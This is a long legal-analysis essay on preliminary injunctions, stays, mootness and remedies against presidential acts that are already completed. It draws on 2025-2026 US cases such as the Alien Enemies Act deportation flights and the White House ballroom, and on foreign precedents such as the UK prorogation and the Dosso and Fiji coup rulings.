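The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Challengers must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a later judgment couldn't make up for it.

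Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges deciding whether to grant a stay give the most weight to whether the party seeking it has made a strong showing that it will win and whether that party will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. They also consider whether a stay would substantially injure others and where the public interest lies.

The *Winter* and *Nken* tests are similar but put the burden on different parties. Challengers seeking an injunction under *Winter* have to show that waiting would cause them irreparable harm. If the government loses and seeks a stay under *Nken*, it has to show that obeying the order would cause it irreparable harm. If judges accept that any block on an elected president is irreparable harm, the government has one of the two main factors in its favor whenever it applies for a stay.

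In 1986, Judge Richard Posner reduced the choice to a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the challenger is right, *H* the irreparable harm to the challenger if the judge wrongly refuses an order, and *G* the harm to the government if the judge wrongly grants one. An order is worth granting when:

qH > (1 − q)G

Suppose the challenger has a 40 percent chance of being right and would lose 50 units if wrongly refused an order, while the government would lose 20 if wrongly blocked. The expected loss is then 20 units from refusing the order and 12 from granting it, so a court using the formula would grant it, but if "probably" means more likely than not, a court applying *Winter* would refuse. The difference matters most when a president claims a power that no court has considered before, because few judges will be sure of the law in the first week.

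The time each stage takes varies widely. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* lists when the administration applied to the justices and when they ruled. The table combines some of those dates with others from the cases below.

| Stage | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Request to temporary order covering a whole group | Deportation flights | 8.5 hours |
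| Lawsuit to preliminary injunction | White House ballroom | 109 days |
| Injunction to ruling on an expedited appeal | White House ballroom | 129 days |
| Supreme Court application to ruling | White House ballroom | 18 days |
| Supreme Court application to ruling | National Guard in Illinois | 67 days |
| Supreme Court application to ruling | Lisa Cook | 284 days |

Delay helps whichever side the court order in force favors. In Illinois it helped the challengers, because an order blocking deployment of the National Guard stayed in force while the justices considered the case.

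### The deportation flights of March 15, 2025

On Friday, March 14, 2025, President Trump apparently signed a proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He did not publish it until the next afternoon. By then, officials had gathered many Venezuelan detainees at a site near Harlingen, Texas. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed that Saturday's events in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), using flight-tracking data because the government would not give him the flight times.

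| Time | In court | On the ground and in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five detainees sue | |
| Early morning | | Officials bus scores of detainees to an airport and start boarding three planes |
| 9:40 a.m. | Boasberg bars the removal of the five | Officials take several of the five off the planes |
| 10:15 a.m. | The five ask for an order covering everyone in their position; the government wants to wait until Monday | |
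| Just after 11:00 a.m. | Boasberg sets a hearing for 5:00 p.m. | |
| 3:53 p.m. | | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| About 4:15 p.m. | The detainees' lawyer warns of two flights that afternoon | |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that the government's lawyer can find out about flights | |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | | Two planes take off |
| Shortly after 6:00 p.m. | The government's lawyer says he has no flight details to share | |
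| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg orders the return of anyone covered who is on a plane | The two planes have left US airspace, according to the government |
| 7:25 p.m. | Boasberg issues the written order | |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | | The planes land in Honduras, where they wait for several hours |
| After midnight | | The planes land in El Salvador, and most passengers go to a prison there |

The order protecting the whole group took eight and a half hours, which is remarkably fast for an order of that kind, but the planes had left about an hour earlier. They took off during a 38-minute recess that Boasberg had called to find out whether any were leaving. The morning order had reached the airport in time to get people off the planes, so a brief freeze covering everyone would probably have kept the rest in Texas. But at 10:15 a.m. the proclamation was still secret, and the government had not said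 whether it would pause removals.

The evening order still came about five hours before the planes reached El Salvador. The government later argued that the order barred only taking people out of US territory, which had already happened. Boasberg thought it plainly also covered handing them to a foreign jailer, and he had told the government's lawyer to have people returned even if a plane was in the air. Bringing them back was physically possible. El Salvador apparently refused to accept women or Central Americans, and a Venezuelan and a Nicaraguan passenger swore that they were flown back to the United States. The court had ruled in time to prevent the handover, but the lag continued because nobody enforced the ruling.

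On April 7, the Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders, ruling that the detainees should have sued in Texas, using a different procedure. All the justices agreed that the government must give people notice and a chance to go to court before removing them under the Act. The ruling came too late for the men in the Salvadoran prison, who stayed there until a prisoner swap with Venezuela in the summer of 2025, according to CNN (2026).

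Punishment has taken longer still. Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt on April 16, 2025, reasoning that people must obey even a mistaken order until a court reverses it. In August an appeals panel voted two to one to set the finding aside. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations*, the majority found the order too ambiguous to support a criminal charge and thought Boasberg had used the threat of contempt to coerce the executive. CBS News reported that the full appeals court let that ruling stand but allowed the inquiry to continue. Boasberg resumed it in November.

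A second panel ordered Boasberg to stop his contempt inquiry in April 2026. *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (Lederman, 2026) argues that this panel effectively condoned a plot by senior Justice Department officials to disable judicial review. The full court vacated the panel's ruling on June 22 (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). It heard three hours of argument on September 29, more than 18 months after the flights. The government's lawyer said that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job, not a judge's, and several judges sounded skeptical (Associated Press, 2026, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*). If the government is right, officials accused of defying a court can be investigated only by prosecutors who work for the same president.

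### The White House ballroom

In July 2025, the White House announced a privately funded, 90,000-square-foot ballroom and promised to work with preservation bodies. The National Park Service concluded in August that the building would permanently damage the historic landscape, but it didn't publish its assessment. According to the later appeals ruling in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (Millett and Garcia, 2026), Trump had the whole East Wing demolished in three days in October, without notice. But the Supreme Court's opinion dates the end of the demolition to December.

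The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, asked for a pause, received no reply, and sued on December 12. The East Wing had already been demolished, so the dispute was about what would replace it. The Trust relied mainly on a 1912 law that prohibits building on federal parkland in Washington without express authority from Congress.

In December, the government's lawyers told the district judge that above-ground work would not start before April and that nothing irreversible would happen underground. The judge refused a temporary restraining order because the harm wasn't imminent enough, but he warned the government to be ready to remove any underground work that fixed the ballroom's size. In February he refused a preliminary injunction because he doubted that the statute the Trust relied on applied to the president's household office, which the lawyers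 had told him was running the project.

The government first said that the Park Service had no role, but after the Trust revised its claims, it argued that the Park Service had the authority to build. In January, it called the ballroom and the bunker beneath it independent, but after the judge issued an injunction on March 31, 2026, it described them as inseparable. The court needed additional time to resolve each change of position, and construction continued meanwhile.

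The injunction never took effect. The judge delayed it for 14 days so that the government could appeal, and the appeals court extended the delay by a week and asked him to clarify the order. On April 16 he limited it to above-ground construction, with exceptions for security. The next day the appeals court issued an administrative stay, which lasted until August.

On August 7, Millett and Garcia upheld the injunction over a dissent by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the ballroom was a decision for Congress and "not a matter for Executive self-help". They let construction continue for two more weeks, which gave the government time to apply to the Supreme Court. It did so on August 13, according to the Court's docket, *No. 26A203* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts granted another administrative stay on August 21, hours before the halt would have begun, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme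 Court lets White House continue construction on Trump's $400 million ballroom*.

Ten days later, the justices voted 5 to 4 to let construction continue. The majority in the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) found that the Trust probably lacked standing, which requires whoever sues to have suffered a concrete injury of their own. It did not decide whether the ballroom was legal. The Trust relied on one member, the architectural historian Alison Hoagland, who regularly visits the area and said the ballroom would spoil her view and study of the White House. The majority called this mere offense and reasoned that if it were enough for standing, almost anyone could challenge almost anything the government does.

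Roberts dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. He thought the construction was probably unlawful and pointed out that the Court had accepted wanting to see a wild animal as a real interest. People enjoy a historic building mainly by looking at it, so he saw no reason to treat Hoagland differently from someone who hikes beside a river. If Hoagland can't sue, it is hard to see who can, and the remedy may have to come from Congress.

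The stay lasts until the Supreme Court has dealt with the government's request for a full review. The Trust won in two courts, but work did not stop for a single day. ABC News' *SCOTUS greenlights White House ballroom construction* (2026) judged that the stay all but guarantees the building will be substantially complete before any final judgment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the lawsuit as apparently dead. In terms of the reversal window, an injunction would have stopped the cost of undoing the project from rising, and each stay let it rise again.

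The majority accepted that a half-finished structure would be hard to secure if work stopped, and counted this as one of the harms. Part of that structure existed only because earlier stays had let construction proceed. A builder who gains time from one stay may therefore have a stronger case for the next.

### Rebecca Slaughter and Lisa Cook

An official whom a president dismisses unlawfully also needs interim relief. Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The law lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump cited none of these. In August he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve Board, citing an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law lets a president remove a member of that board only "for cause" but doesn't list the causes, and the meaning of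 the phrase was a central dispute in Cook's case.

District judges ruled for both women. Slaughter won a final judgment in July and went back to work twice that summer, each time for a few days before a higher court intervened. On September 22, the Supreme Court stayed the judgment and agreed to hear the case. Cook won a preliminary injunction on September 9, and the government asked the Supreme Court for a stay on September 18. The justices put off deciding on that request until after oral argument in January 2026, which left Cook in her post.

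When the Supreme Court decided both cases on June 29, 2026, Slaughter had been out of office for all but a few days of the previous 15 months, while Cook had kept her seat throughout. Slaughter's final judgment from the district court had protected her less in practice than a temporary order protected Cook. Even a complete victory could not have let Slaughter vote on decisions the commission had already made.

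The Court had indicated in May 2025 why it might treat them differently. In a case about two other dismissed officials, it said that the government risks more harm when a removed officer keeps exercising executive power than a wrongly removed officer does when kept out of office. The same order distinguished the Federal Reserve from other agencies because of its unusual structure and history. A plotter who wanted to replace the heads of several agencies therefore could not count on the same interim treatment for all of them.

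### *Trump v. CASA* and the reach of an order

An interim order can also fail because it protects too few people. On the day of the deportation flights, the 9:40 a.m. order covered five men, and everyone else depended on a second order. Until June 2025, district judges often avoided this problem with universal injunctions, which barred the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who had not sued.

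*Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025, largely ended universal injunctions. It arose from three lawsuits against Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The administration asked the Supreme Court to rule only on how far the injunctions could reach, not on whether the order was constitutional. The Court held, six to three, that the Judiciary Act of 1789 doesn't generally authorize universal injunctions. A judge may still give the plaintiffs "complete relief", even if that happens to help others. The Court gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music, where an order to turn it off for one household necessarily helps the whole street.

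The dissenters warned that many people would have no practical protection. Justice Elena Kagan had also worried at the hearing that the citizenship question might never reach the Supreme Court, since an administration that kept losing to individual plaintiffs would have little reason to appeal.

The legal scholar Richard Re, quoted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy post *Was CASA Really Worth It?*, argues that both predictions failed. Other judges quickly blocked the citizenship order, so it did not take effect, and the government asked the Supreme Court to rule on its legality, as it had promised. The post adds that the administration gained almost nothing from winning, because it had pledged to follow the Supreme Court's decisions and district judges went on blocking its policies nationwide by other means.

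*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni 2026) describes other ways for courts to protect people who haven't sued. Some disputes can't be divided among plaintiffs, such as whether the government may fund a border wall. In others, a narrower order would be unworkable. For example, in a case brought by a group of states, an appeals court upheld a nationwide block on the citizenship order because families move between states. Judges may also be able to set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law governing how agencies make decisions. A class action lets a few plaintiffs represent everyone in their position, and states or associations can sue on behalf of many people.

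Sohoni is less reassuring about how the administration has used the ruling. The administration reads *CASA* as a much broader ban and accuses judges who grant wide relief of defying the Supreme Court. She fears that this will damage the courts' standing, whichever reading is correct.

Re's evidence comes from a policy that was easy to challenge. Trump had published the citizenship order months earlier, and the Supreme Court delayed it for another 30 days. A judge in New Hampshire protected a nationwide class within 13 days. The deportation flights left courts far less time. Boasberg used the class-action route that Sohoni describes and set up a class within a single hearing, but even that was too slow. For an act planned in secret and finished in a day, losing the universal injunction, which needs no class, could matter much more than it did for the citizenship order.

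### Whose harm should count

The dispute over the Supreme Court's stays is mostly about what happens if an early assessment of a case is wrong. In the ballroom case, the majority weighed Hoagland's view against sworn statements from the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the Secret Service and other agencies that stopping work would endanger the bunker and the people the building was meant to protect. The majority also treated an injunction that exceeds a judge's authority as a harm to the executive in itself.

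The case for giving the executive this benefit is that a president has only four years. If judges had wrongly kept Slaughter in office for 15 months, the president and the voters who elected him would have lost control of her seat for nearly a third of his term, and no later ruling could have restored that time. Challengers can also look for a sympathetic judge among the many district judges, so letting any one of them block a national policy for years would give great power to unelected officials.

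*Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy* examines the 18 interim orders on presidential action that the Supreme Court issued from January 20 to August 20, 2025. The administration won the vast majority, but the essay rejects the view that the justices were appeasing a lawbreaking president. It identifies the main theme as the Court's protection of its own final say over federal law. The number of wins can't settle whether the justices were appeasing the president, because the administration chooses which lower-court losses to bring to them and may pick those it expects them to reverse.

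Critics reply that the Court often lets probably illegal actions continue. Roberts wrote that the ballroom ruling was "no victory for the separation of powers". The law professor Steve Vladeck complains that the ruling's defenders mostly dismiss the Court's own 1992 precedent on standing as wrong, and that no serious commentator defends the project's legality.

The balancing also left out Congress, the institution with the most at stake. If the Trust is right, the president made a decision that belonged to Congress. But Congress was not a party, so the majority weighed only one woman's view of a building against the government's interests. Judges could correct this under the public-interest factor by counting the loss of another branch's power as a harm. Millett and Garcia came closer to doing so, because they insisted that Congress had to approve even security-related changes to the White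 House.

Wrongly letting a president proceed can also do more lasting harm than wrongly stopping one. A president who is stopped and later wins the case can usually start again, though with less time left, while challengers who win after the project has gone ahead may have nothing left to recover. Judges who are unsure can sometimes reduce both risks with a narrower order, as the district judge tried to do by permitting work on the bunker. This works only if the parts of a project can be separated, which gives the government a reason to claim that they can't.

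## Courts and actions already completed

When interim relief fails or comes too late, judges have to deal with an act that has already been completed. They may find the case moot, declare the act void and try to restore the earlier position, leave the act standing and award money, or accept it as the new legal situation.

### When a case becomes moot

Mootness is the rule that a court will not decide a dispute in which it can no longer give effective relief. A lawsuit to save a building normally becomes moot once the building has been demolished, unless the plaintiffs are also seeking damages.

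In US federal courts, a case is moot only if no effective relief is possible at all. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities had already obtained the tapes that the church wanted to keep from them. The Supreme Court held that the case was not moot because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies.

Courts make exceptions. A government usually can't end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct, since it could resume it once the judge dismissed the case. It has to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to recur. Courts will also hear a dispute that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that the act ends before a court can rule on it and the same people can expect to face it again. A ten-day emergency decree might qualify. A class action can continue for the other members after the person who brought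 it no longer has a claim. These exceptions let a court rule on the law, but they don't restore what anyone has lost.

Under another rule, which the Supreme Court confirmed in the eviction case *Porter v. Lee* (1946), a judge can order defendants to undo what they did after learning of a request for an injunction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawyers challenging the White House ballroom accused the administration of trying to "outrun the courts" by accelerating construction. In principle, a judge who found the project unlawful could order the government to take it down, but few judges seem likely to do that to a nearly finished building that cost $400 million.

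### The US Institute of Peace

The US Institute of Peace is an independent nonprofit corporation created by Congress. According to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, President Trump dismissed its appointed board members on March 14, 2025, without invoking the grounds for removal listed in the institute's statute. The three remaining members, who sat on the board because of other offices they held, then replaced the institute's president. On March 17, government agents entered the institute's headquarters and expelled its leaders. The institute and five board members sued the next day (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*).

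Judge Beryl Howell refused a temporary restraining order on March 19. She thought the dismissals had violated the statute, but she couldn't yet tell whether the statute was constitutional, because that depended on whether the institute belonged to the executive branch. The same uncertainty affected the claim of irreparable harm, since the dismissed members could be harmed as board members only if they were still entitled to be on the board.

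By March 29, the new leadership had transferred the headquarters building to the government's property agency. Two days later, the institute's lawyers asked Judge Howell to stop the transfer. On April 1 she ruled that the part of the request about the building was moot, because the deal was "no longer merely 'proposed' but done".

Howell also declined to freeze the more than $20 million that was still in the institute's bank accounts, partly because the lawyers had conceded that the lawsuit could continue even after a transfer. She therefore didn't need a freeze to protect her power to decide the case, and the chance of undoing a transfer later counted against preventing it. The lawyers had warned that undoing it might be slow, since federal law bars preliminary injunctions that take real property away from the United States.

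On May 19, Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful and that everything the illegitimate leaders had done was "null and void". Her reasoning also covered the transfer of the building, which in April she had treated as finished, so it too had no legal effect. The board and its acting president got the institute back, WAVY reported, and staff began trying to restart its work. On June 27, 39 days after the ruling, the D.C. Circuit stayed the judgment, finding that the institute exercised substantial executive power and that the president would probably win.

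The administration has apparently controlled the institute ever since. The appeals court put the case on hold in September 2025 to wait for the Supreme Court's ruling in Rebecca Slaughter's case. In November it refused a request to lift part of the stay to protect the institute's assets, because it saw no change in circumstances.

The president won the Slaughter case in June 2026, when the Supreme Court (2026) reversed the judgment in Slaughter's favor. *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building* (Fayaz, 2026) reports that the institute was back in court that September, trying to stop the administration from carving Trump's name into its headquarters. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, reports that the D.C. Circuit blocked the carving on September 30 but left the takeover in place under the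 2025 stay, so the administration kept the building. The carving was the one step that would have been physically hard to reverse, since the name workers had put on the building the previous December was only bolted on.

The Slaughter ruling may not decide the institute's case, because Howell held that the institute is outside the executive branch. Appeals judges are still working out how far Slaughter reaches. *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* (Katz, 2026) reports a November 10 decision that upheld job protections at the government broadcaster. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) describes how, a week later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered Trump's bid to remove members of two obscure government boards.

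### Void from the start

Howell's ruling rested on the old idea that an act without legal authority was never valid and a court merely points this out. The best-known recent use of this idea was in Britain. In August 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament, which ends a session and sends members home, for about five weeks, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. The prorogation began in the early hours of September 10.

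On September 24, all 11 UK Supreme Court justices who heard the case ruled that the advice to prorogue Parliament was unlawful, because the government had given no reasonable justification for stopping Parliament from doing its work. The resulting order was void too. The justices compared the document royal commissioners had carried into the House of Lords to a blank piece of paper. Parliament had therefore never been prorogued, and nobody had to recall it. The Speaker announced that the House of Commons would sit the next morning, and it did.

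Members lost two weeks of sittings, which no court could restore. A bill on repairing the parliamentary buildings had received royal assent during the void ceremony, so it needed assent again.

The idea is much harder to apply to an act that has stood for years, because everything built on a void act ought to be void too. Judges have several ways to avoid that result. One is the de facto officer doctrine, under which the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office can bind others even if the appointment later proves defective. Without it, a flaw in a registrar's appointment could mean that a couple was never married. But in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine against a man who had challenged the appointment of his military judges in good time. Anyone facing an official whose appointment is doubtful therefore has a reason to object early.

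In 1985, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that nearly all the laws Manitoba had passed since 1890 were invalid because they were written only in English and not also in French, as the constitution required. Striking them down would have left the province almost without law, so the court treated them as temporarily valid while officials translated them.

American judges sometimes leave an agency's unlawful rule in force while the agency corrects it, and one factor they weigh is how disruptive removing it would be. That is sensible for a technical mistake in a rule about air pollution. But it also gives an official acting in bad faith a reason to make an act disruptive to undo, because the disruption can make a court less likely to undo it.

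### Undoing an act or paying for it

A court can also leave an act in place and make the government pay compensation. In *Some Realism About Constitutional Remedies*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, Schmidt and Metzger argue that this remedy isn't enough when an executive obeys the law only when forced to.

They observe that officials apply most public law to themselves, without a judge. They contrast this with the "bad man" described by the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who treats law only as a prediction of what courts will force him to do. If courts could award only damages, a president who thought this way could lose in court and still achieve all his aims. A permanent government fund pays the damages, often years later, when someone else may be president. For example, if a court could award only money for the unlawful firing of the Federal Reserve's chair, the firing would cost the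 government the chair's salary, which was $250,600 in 2025.

When the Trump administration cancels grants, it argues that recipients must sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally can't issue injunctions. The Supreme Court tentatively accepted this argument by 5 votes to 4 in a 2025 case about education grants. But many recipients are nonprofits that may have to close before any money arrives.

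The other dispute is over whether courts can block an official's removal. Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that they can't, because the English-style courts of equity that existed at the founding apparently had no such power. Schmidt and Metzger reply that the courts of law did, through writs of mandamus, which could restore people to public office, and writs of quo warranto ("by what authority"), which tested whether someone was entitled to hold one. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall rejected damages as a substitute for the office, writing that an applicant "has a right to the office itself, or to nothing". Federal courts merged law and equity in 1938.

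Schmidt and Metzger see two further advantages in injunctions. An injunction binds many officials besides the president. Each of them risks contempt for disobeying, and some will care about the law or their own reputations. An injunction can also address public harms that salary payments do not, such as an agency left with too few members to make decisions.

The reasoning about incentives is sound, but injunctions deter only if they take effect early. Suppose a president values control of an agency for a full 48-month term at 100, and wrongfully removing its head would cost the government 5 in back pay. Damages wouldn't deter him even if he paid them personally. An injunction that took effect after one month would leave him with about 2. If stays kept the official out for 15 months, he would keep about 31 despite losing in the end. The Institute of Peace won the full remedy that Schmidt and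 Metzger want, but its board had control for less than six weeks.

The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026 are a useful test because what the government had taken was money. Trump began imposing them under an emergency statute in February 2025. The Court of International Trade ruled against them that May, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals and assured the courts that it would refund the challengers if they won. By the final ruling, it had collected well over $100 billion. The majority gave no instructions on refunds, a process that Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted would be a "mess". In March, the trade court ordered customs officials to start returning the duties.

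So a monetary remedy can undo a great deal, even after a year. But refunds go to the importers who paid the duties, not to shoppers who paid higher prices, and they can't revive a small firm that had already closed. The ruling also didn't cancel the trade concessions other governments had made under the threat of the tariffs. On the day he lost, Trump announced a replacement tariff under a different law. He had achieved some of his aims despite losing in court, much as Schmidt and Metzger would expect, although the government had to give back the revenue.

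Their argument also depends on a president obeying the Supreme Court, which they openly assume. If he wouldn't, damages might be safer, and they concede that a president is less likely to reject a court's authority when the remedy doesn't thwart him. They reply that compliance with an inadequate remedy is "nothing to celebrate".

A more basic objection is that judges would have to decide which presidents are "bad men". Schmidt and Metzger cite the firing of senior military lawyers and the president's own remarks, but his defenders say that lower courts are the ones breaking norms. A judge could avoid judging the president's character by asking whether money would repair the harm in the case, as courts of equity have always done. That test would still support an injunction for a dismissed commissioner or a nonprofit about to close.

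### How far the act had hardened

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed most American foreign aid. Trump froze that aid on his first day back in office, and in early February 2025 officials closed the agency's headquarters and began putting nearly all its staff on leave. On March 18, Judge Theodore Chuang found that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling the agency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already announced that 83 percent of its programs were canceled. Chuang's order restored staff members' email and barred the team from making further cuts, but it did not revive the programs. An appeals court stayed the order ten days later, and USAID stopped operating as a separate agency on July 1.

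Voice of America lost staff in a similar way. A judge had ordered the government to keep the broadcaster's employees and contractors, but an appeals panel stayed that part of the order. Lawfare reported that the administration fired 600 contractors in the meantime. The November 2026 ruling protected the director's job, but that job matters less at a broadcaster that has lost much of its staff.

By contrast, courts undid the renaming of the Kennedy Center, a national arts venue in Washington, without much difficulty. Trump had replaced its trustees, the new trustees made him chairman, and his name soon appeared on the building. A federal judge ruled the renaming illegal. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the name was gone by July, although tarps still covered that part of the facade, and that judges had refused to let it return during an appeal.

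India's Supreme Court took far longer to rule on Kashmir. On August 5, 2019, the government began revoking the special constitutional status that the state of Jammu and Kashmir held under Article 370. Parliament then split the state into two territories under central control, and the court let the split take effect that October. In December 2023, more than four years after the revocation began, the judges unanimously upheld it, though they found a flaw in one of the steps the government had used. They didn't decide whether turning the state into a territory was lawful, because the government had promised, without giving a date, to restore statehood.

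In Prussia, Germany's largest state, the court's delay was much shorter. On July 20, 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential emergency decree to remove the Social Democratic caretaker government and take over its powers. The constitutional court refused interim relief five days later. While the case continued, Papen's appointees replaced police chiefs and senior administrators. On October 25, the court ruled that the national government could take over the state's administration temporarily, but that the ousted ministers still represented Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament. The ministers did not regain control of the police or the civil service. When Hitler became chancellor three months later, Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police.

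| Act | Time to main ruling | What undoing it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK prorogation | 14 days | Members returning to their seats | Parliament sat the next day |
| Closure of USAID | About 6 weeks | Recalling staff and reviving thousands of contracts | The agency closed |
| Takeover of the Institute of Peace | 63 days | Returning the offices and restarting work | The board regained control for 39 days |
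| Takeover of Prussia | 97 days | Removing the commissioners and their appointees | The national government kept control |
| US emergency tariffs | About a year | Repaying money | The court ordered refunds |
| Change to Kashmir's status | Over 4 years | Restoring the old status and reuniting the state | The court upheld the change |

The tariffs were easier to undo after a year than USAID's closure was after six weeks, because the government can repay sums it has recorded but can't easily reassemble an organization whose staff and partners have scattered. In terms of the earlier model, how much harder reversal became each day mattered more than the number of days that passed.

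Who had to act also mattered. British legislators wanted to return and could simply walk in, while the board of the Institute of Peace needed the administration to stay out.

The cases can't show how often delay changes a ruling. The Indian and German judges found the acts at least partly lawful, and they might have ruled the same way in the first week. Judges rarely admit that they upheld something because it was too late to undo. An early order that stopped officials from replacing staff or dividing a state would at least have removed the suspicion that delay affected the ruling.

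### Judging a successful usurper

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, wrote a critical analysis of the Prussian judgment, but constitutional lawyers know him better for a theory that later judges used to justify coups. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen explained that every legal rule gets its validity from a higher one. A parking fine is valid because a by-law authorizes it, the by-law because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. At the top is a "basic norm", an assumption that people should obey the constitution, and no further rule supports that assumption.

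Under Kelsen's principle of efficacy, a legal order is valid only if people by and large follow it. If revolutionaries seize power and people start to behave as the new rules require, lawyers have to assume a new basic norm to make sense of what officials are doing. If the revolution fails, the old order continues and the revolutionaries' acts are treason.

Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted a completed coup as lawful in *State v. Dosso*. On October 7, 1958, President Iskander Mirza abolished the constitution and declared martial law. The court then had to decide whether a man convicted by a council of tribal elders could still rely on constitutional rights. On October 27, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir ruled that he couldn't. Munir found the new order effective and wrote that a successful coup was "an internationally recognised legal method of changing a Constitution". That night General Ayub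 Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out.

Three main arguments support the idea that effectiveness creates legality. Most constitutions trace back to a revolution, a conquest or some other break with earlier law, so judges who reject all such breaks would struggle to explain the legal system they serve. People also need to know which rules apply to their contracts and marriages, whoever governs. Finally, judges who keep sitting under a new regime arguably depend on it for their authority, so it is odd for them to call it illegal.

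The usual reply is that Kelsen was describing how lawyers think about a revolution that has already succeeded. He treated effectiveness as a condition of a legal order's validity, not the reason for it, and he did not require judges to endorse a coup. The legal philosopher John Eekelaar argued that some legal principles can survive the fall of a constitution, so judges may consider more than whether the revolution succeeded.

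Ruling early makes the problem worse. When the highest court recognizes a regime, every official learns that resistance is now illegal, so a judge who assesses whether the regime is effective also helps make it effective. If officers and civil servants were still undecided after 20 days, the Dosso judgment gave them another reason to comply.

Courts can uphold the laws that everyday life depends on without recognizing the government that made them as legitimate. After the American Civil War, the US Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a rebel state's acts on matters such as marriage and property could stand, while acts supporting the rebellion were void.

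In July 1968, the Privy Council, the court in London that heard appeals from British territories, ruled on the detention of Daniel Madzimbamuto in *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke*. Ian Smith's white minority government in Rhodesia, which had declared independence from Britain in November 1965, was holding him under emergency powers. The majority held that a usurper doesn't become lawful while the legitimate ruler is still trying to regain control, and that the detention was therefore illegal. Lord Pearce dissented because he would have upheld acts needed for the ordinary running of the country. Smith's government kept Madzimbamuto in detention anyway, and within two months Rhodesian judges ruled that the Privy Council no longer bound them and that the government was lawful.

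In *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972), Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* and rejected its use of Kelsen. A daughter had challenged her father's detention under the martial law that General Yahya Khan declared in 1969. The court called Yahya a usurper, though it allowed that necessity could save some of his government's acts. But Yahya had already lost power in December 1971, after defeat in a war, four months before the ruling. When General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in 1977, the court upheld his takeover on grounds of necessity within about four months, while Zia was in power.

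Fiji's Court of Appeal set a better test in *Republic of Fiji v. Prasad* (2001). In May 2000, gunmen took the government hostage, and the military commander then declared the 1997 constitution abolished. A farmer named Chandrika Prasad asked the courts to declare it still in force. The judges required the new government to prove that it was firmly in control and that people accepted it, and they didn't count submission out of fear as acceptance. The government failed that test, so the constitution survived. The test removes the worst feature of *Dosso*, because a regime can't earn recognition merely by frightening people into obedience. A usurper can still benefit from the passage of time, though, since frightened people may get used to a regime.

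The authorities in Fiji accepted the judgment, at least formally, but the president then dissolved parliament instead of recalling it, and the deposed prime minister didn't return to office. The interim government's leader won the next election. Fiji's military took over again in 2006. In April 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled that takeover unlawful as well, and the next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge.

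### When an executive does not comply

Baude, Bray and Levy's *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* sets out what American judges can do short of that extreme. They can punish disobedience as criminal contempt, but they usually have to ask a government prosecutor to bring the case. A judge can appoint a private lawyer instead, though some justices doubt this power, and the president can pardon anyone who is convicted. In civil contempt, judges can fine or detain people until they comply, but higher courts have sometimes backed down when a confrontation grew serious, leaving the judge who started it defeated. It is unclear whether the old power to summon ordinary citizens to enforce a judgment still exists, or what using it would involve today.

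Judges tend to bargain over compliance. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor who studied contempt cases against federal agencies, found that a court order often begins a long negotiation in which the agency repeatedly asks for more time. Judges, he writes, "quite often proceed cautiously, hold back, and relent". This patience may keep an agency cooperating on a routine matter, but it is dangerous when the agency's action is becoming harder to reverse, because a one-month extension gives the agency as much time as a month of refusing to comply.

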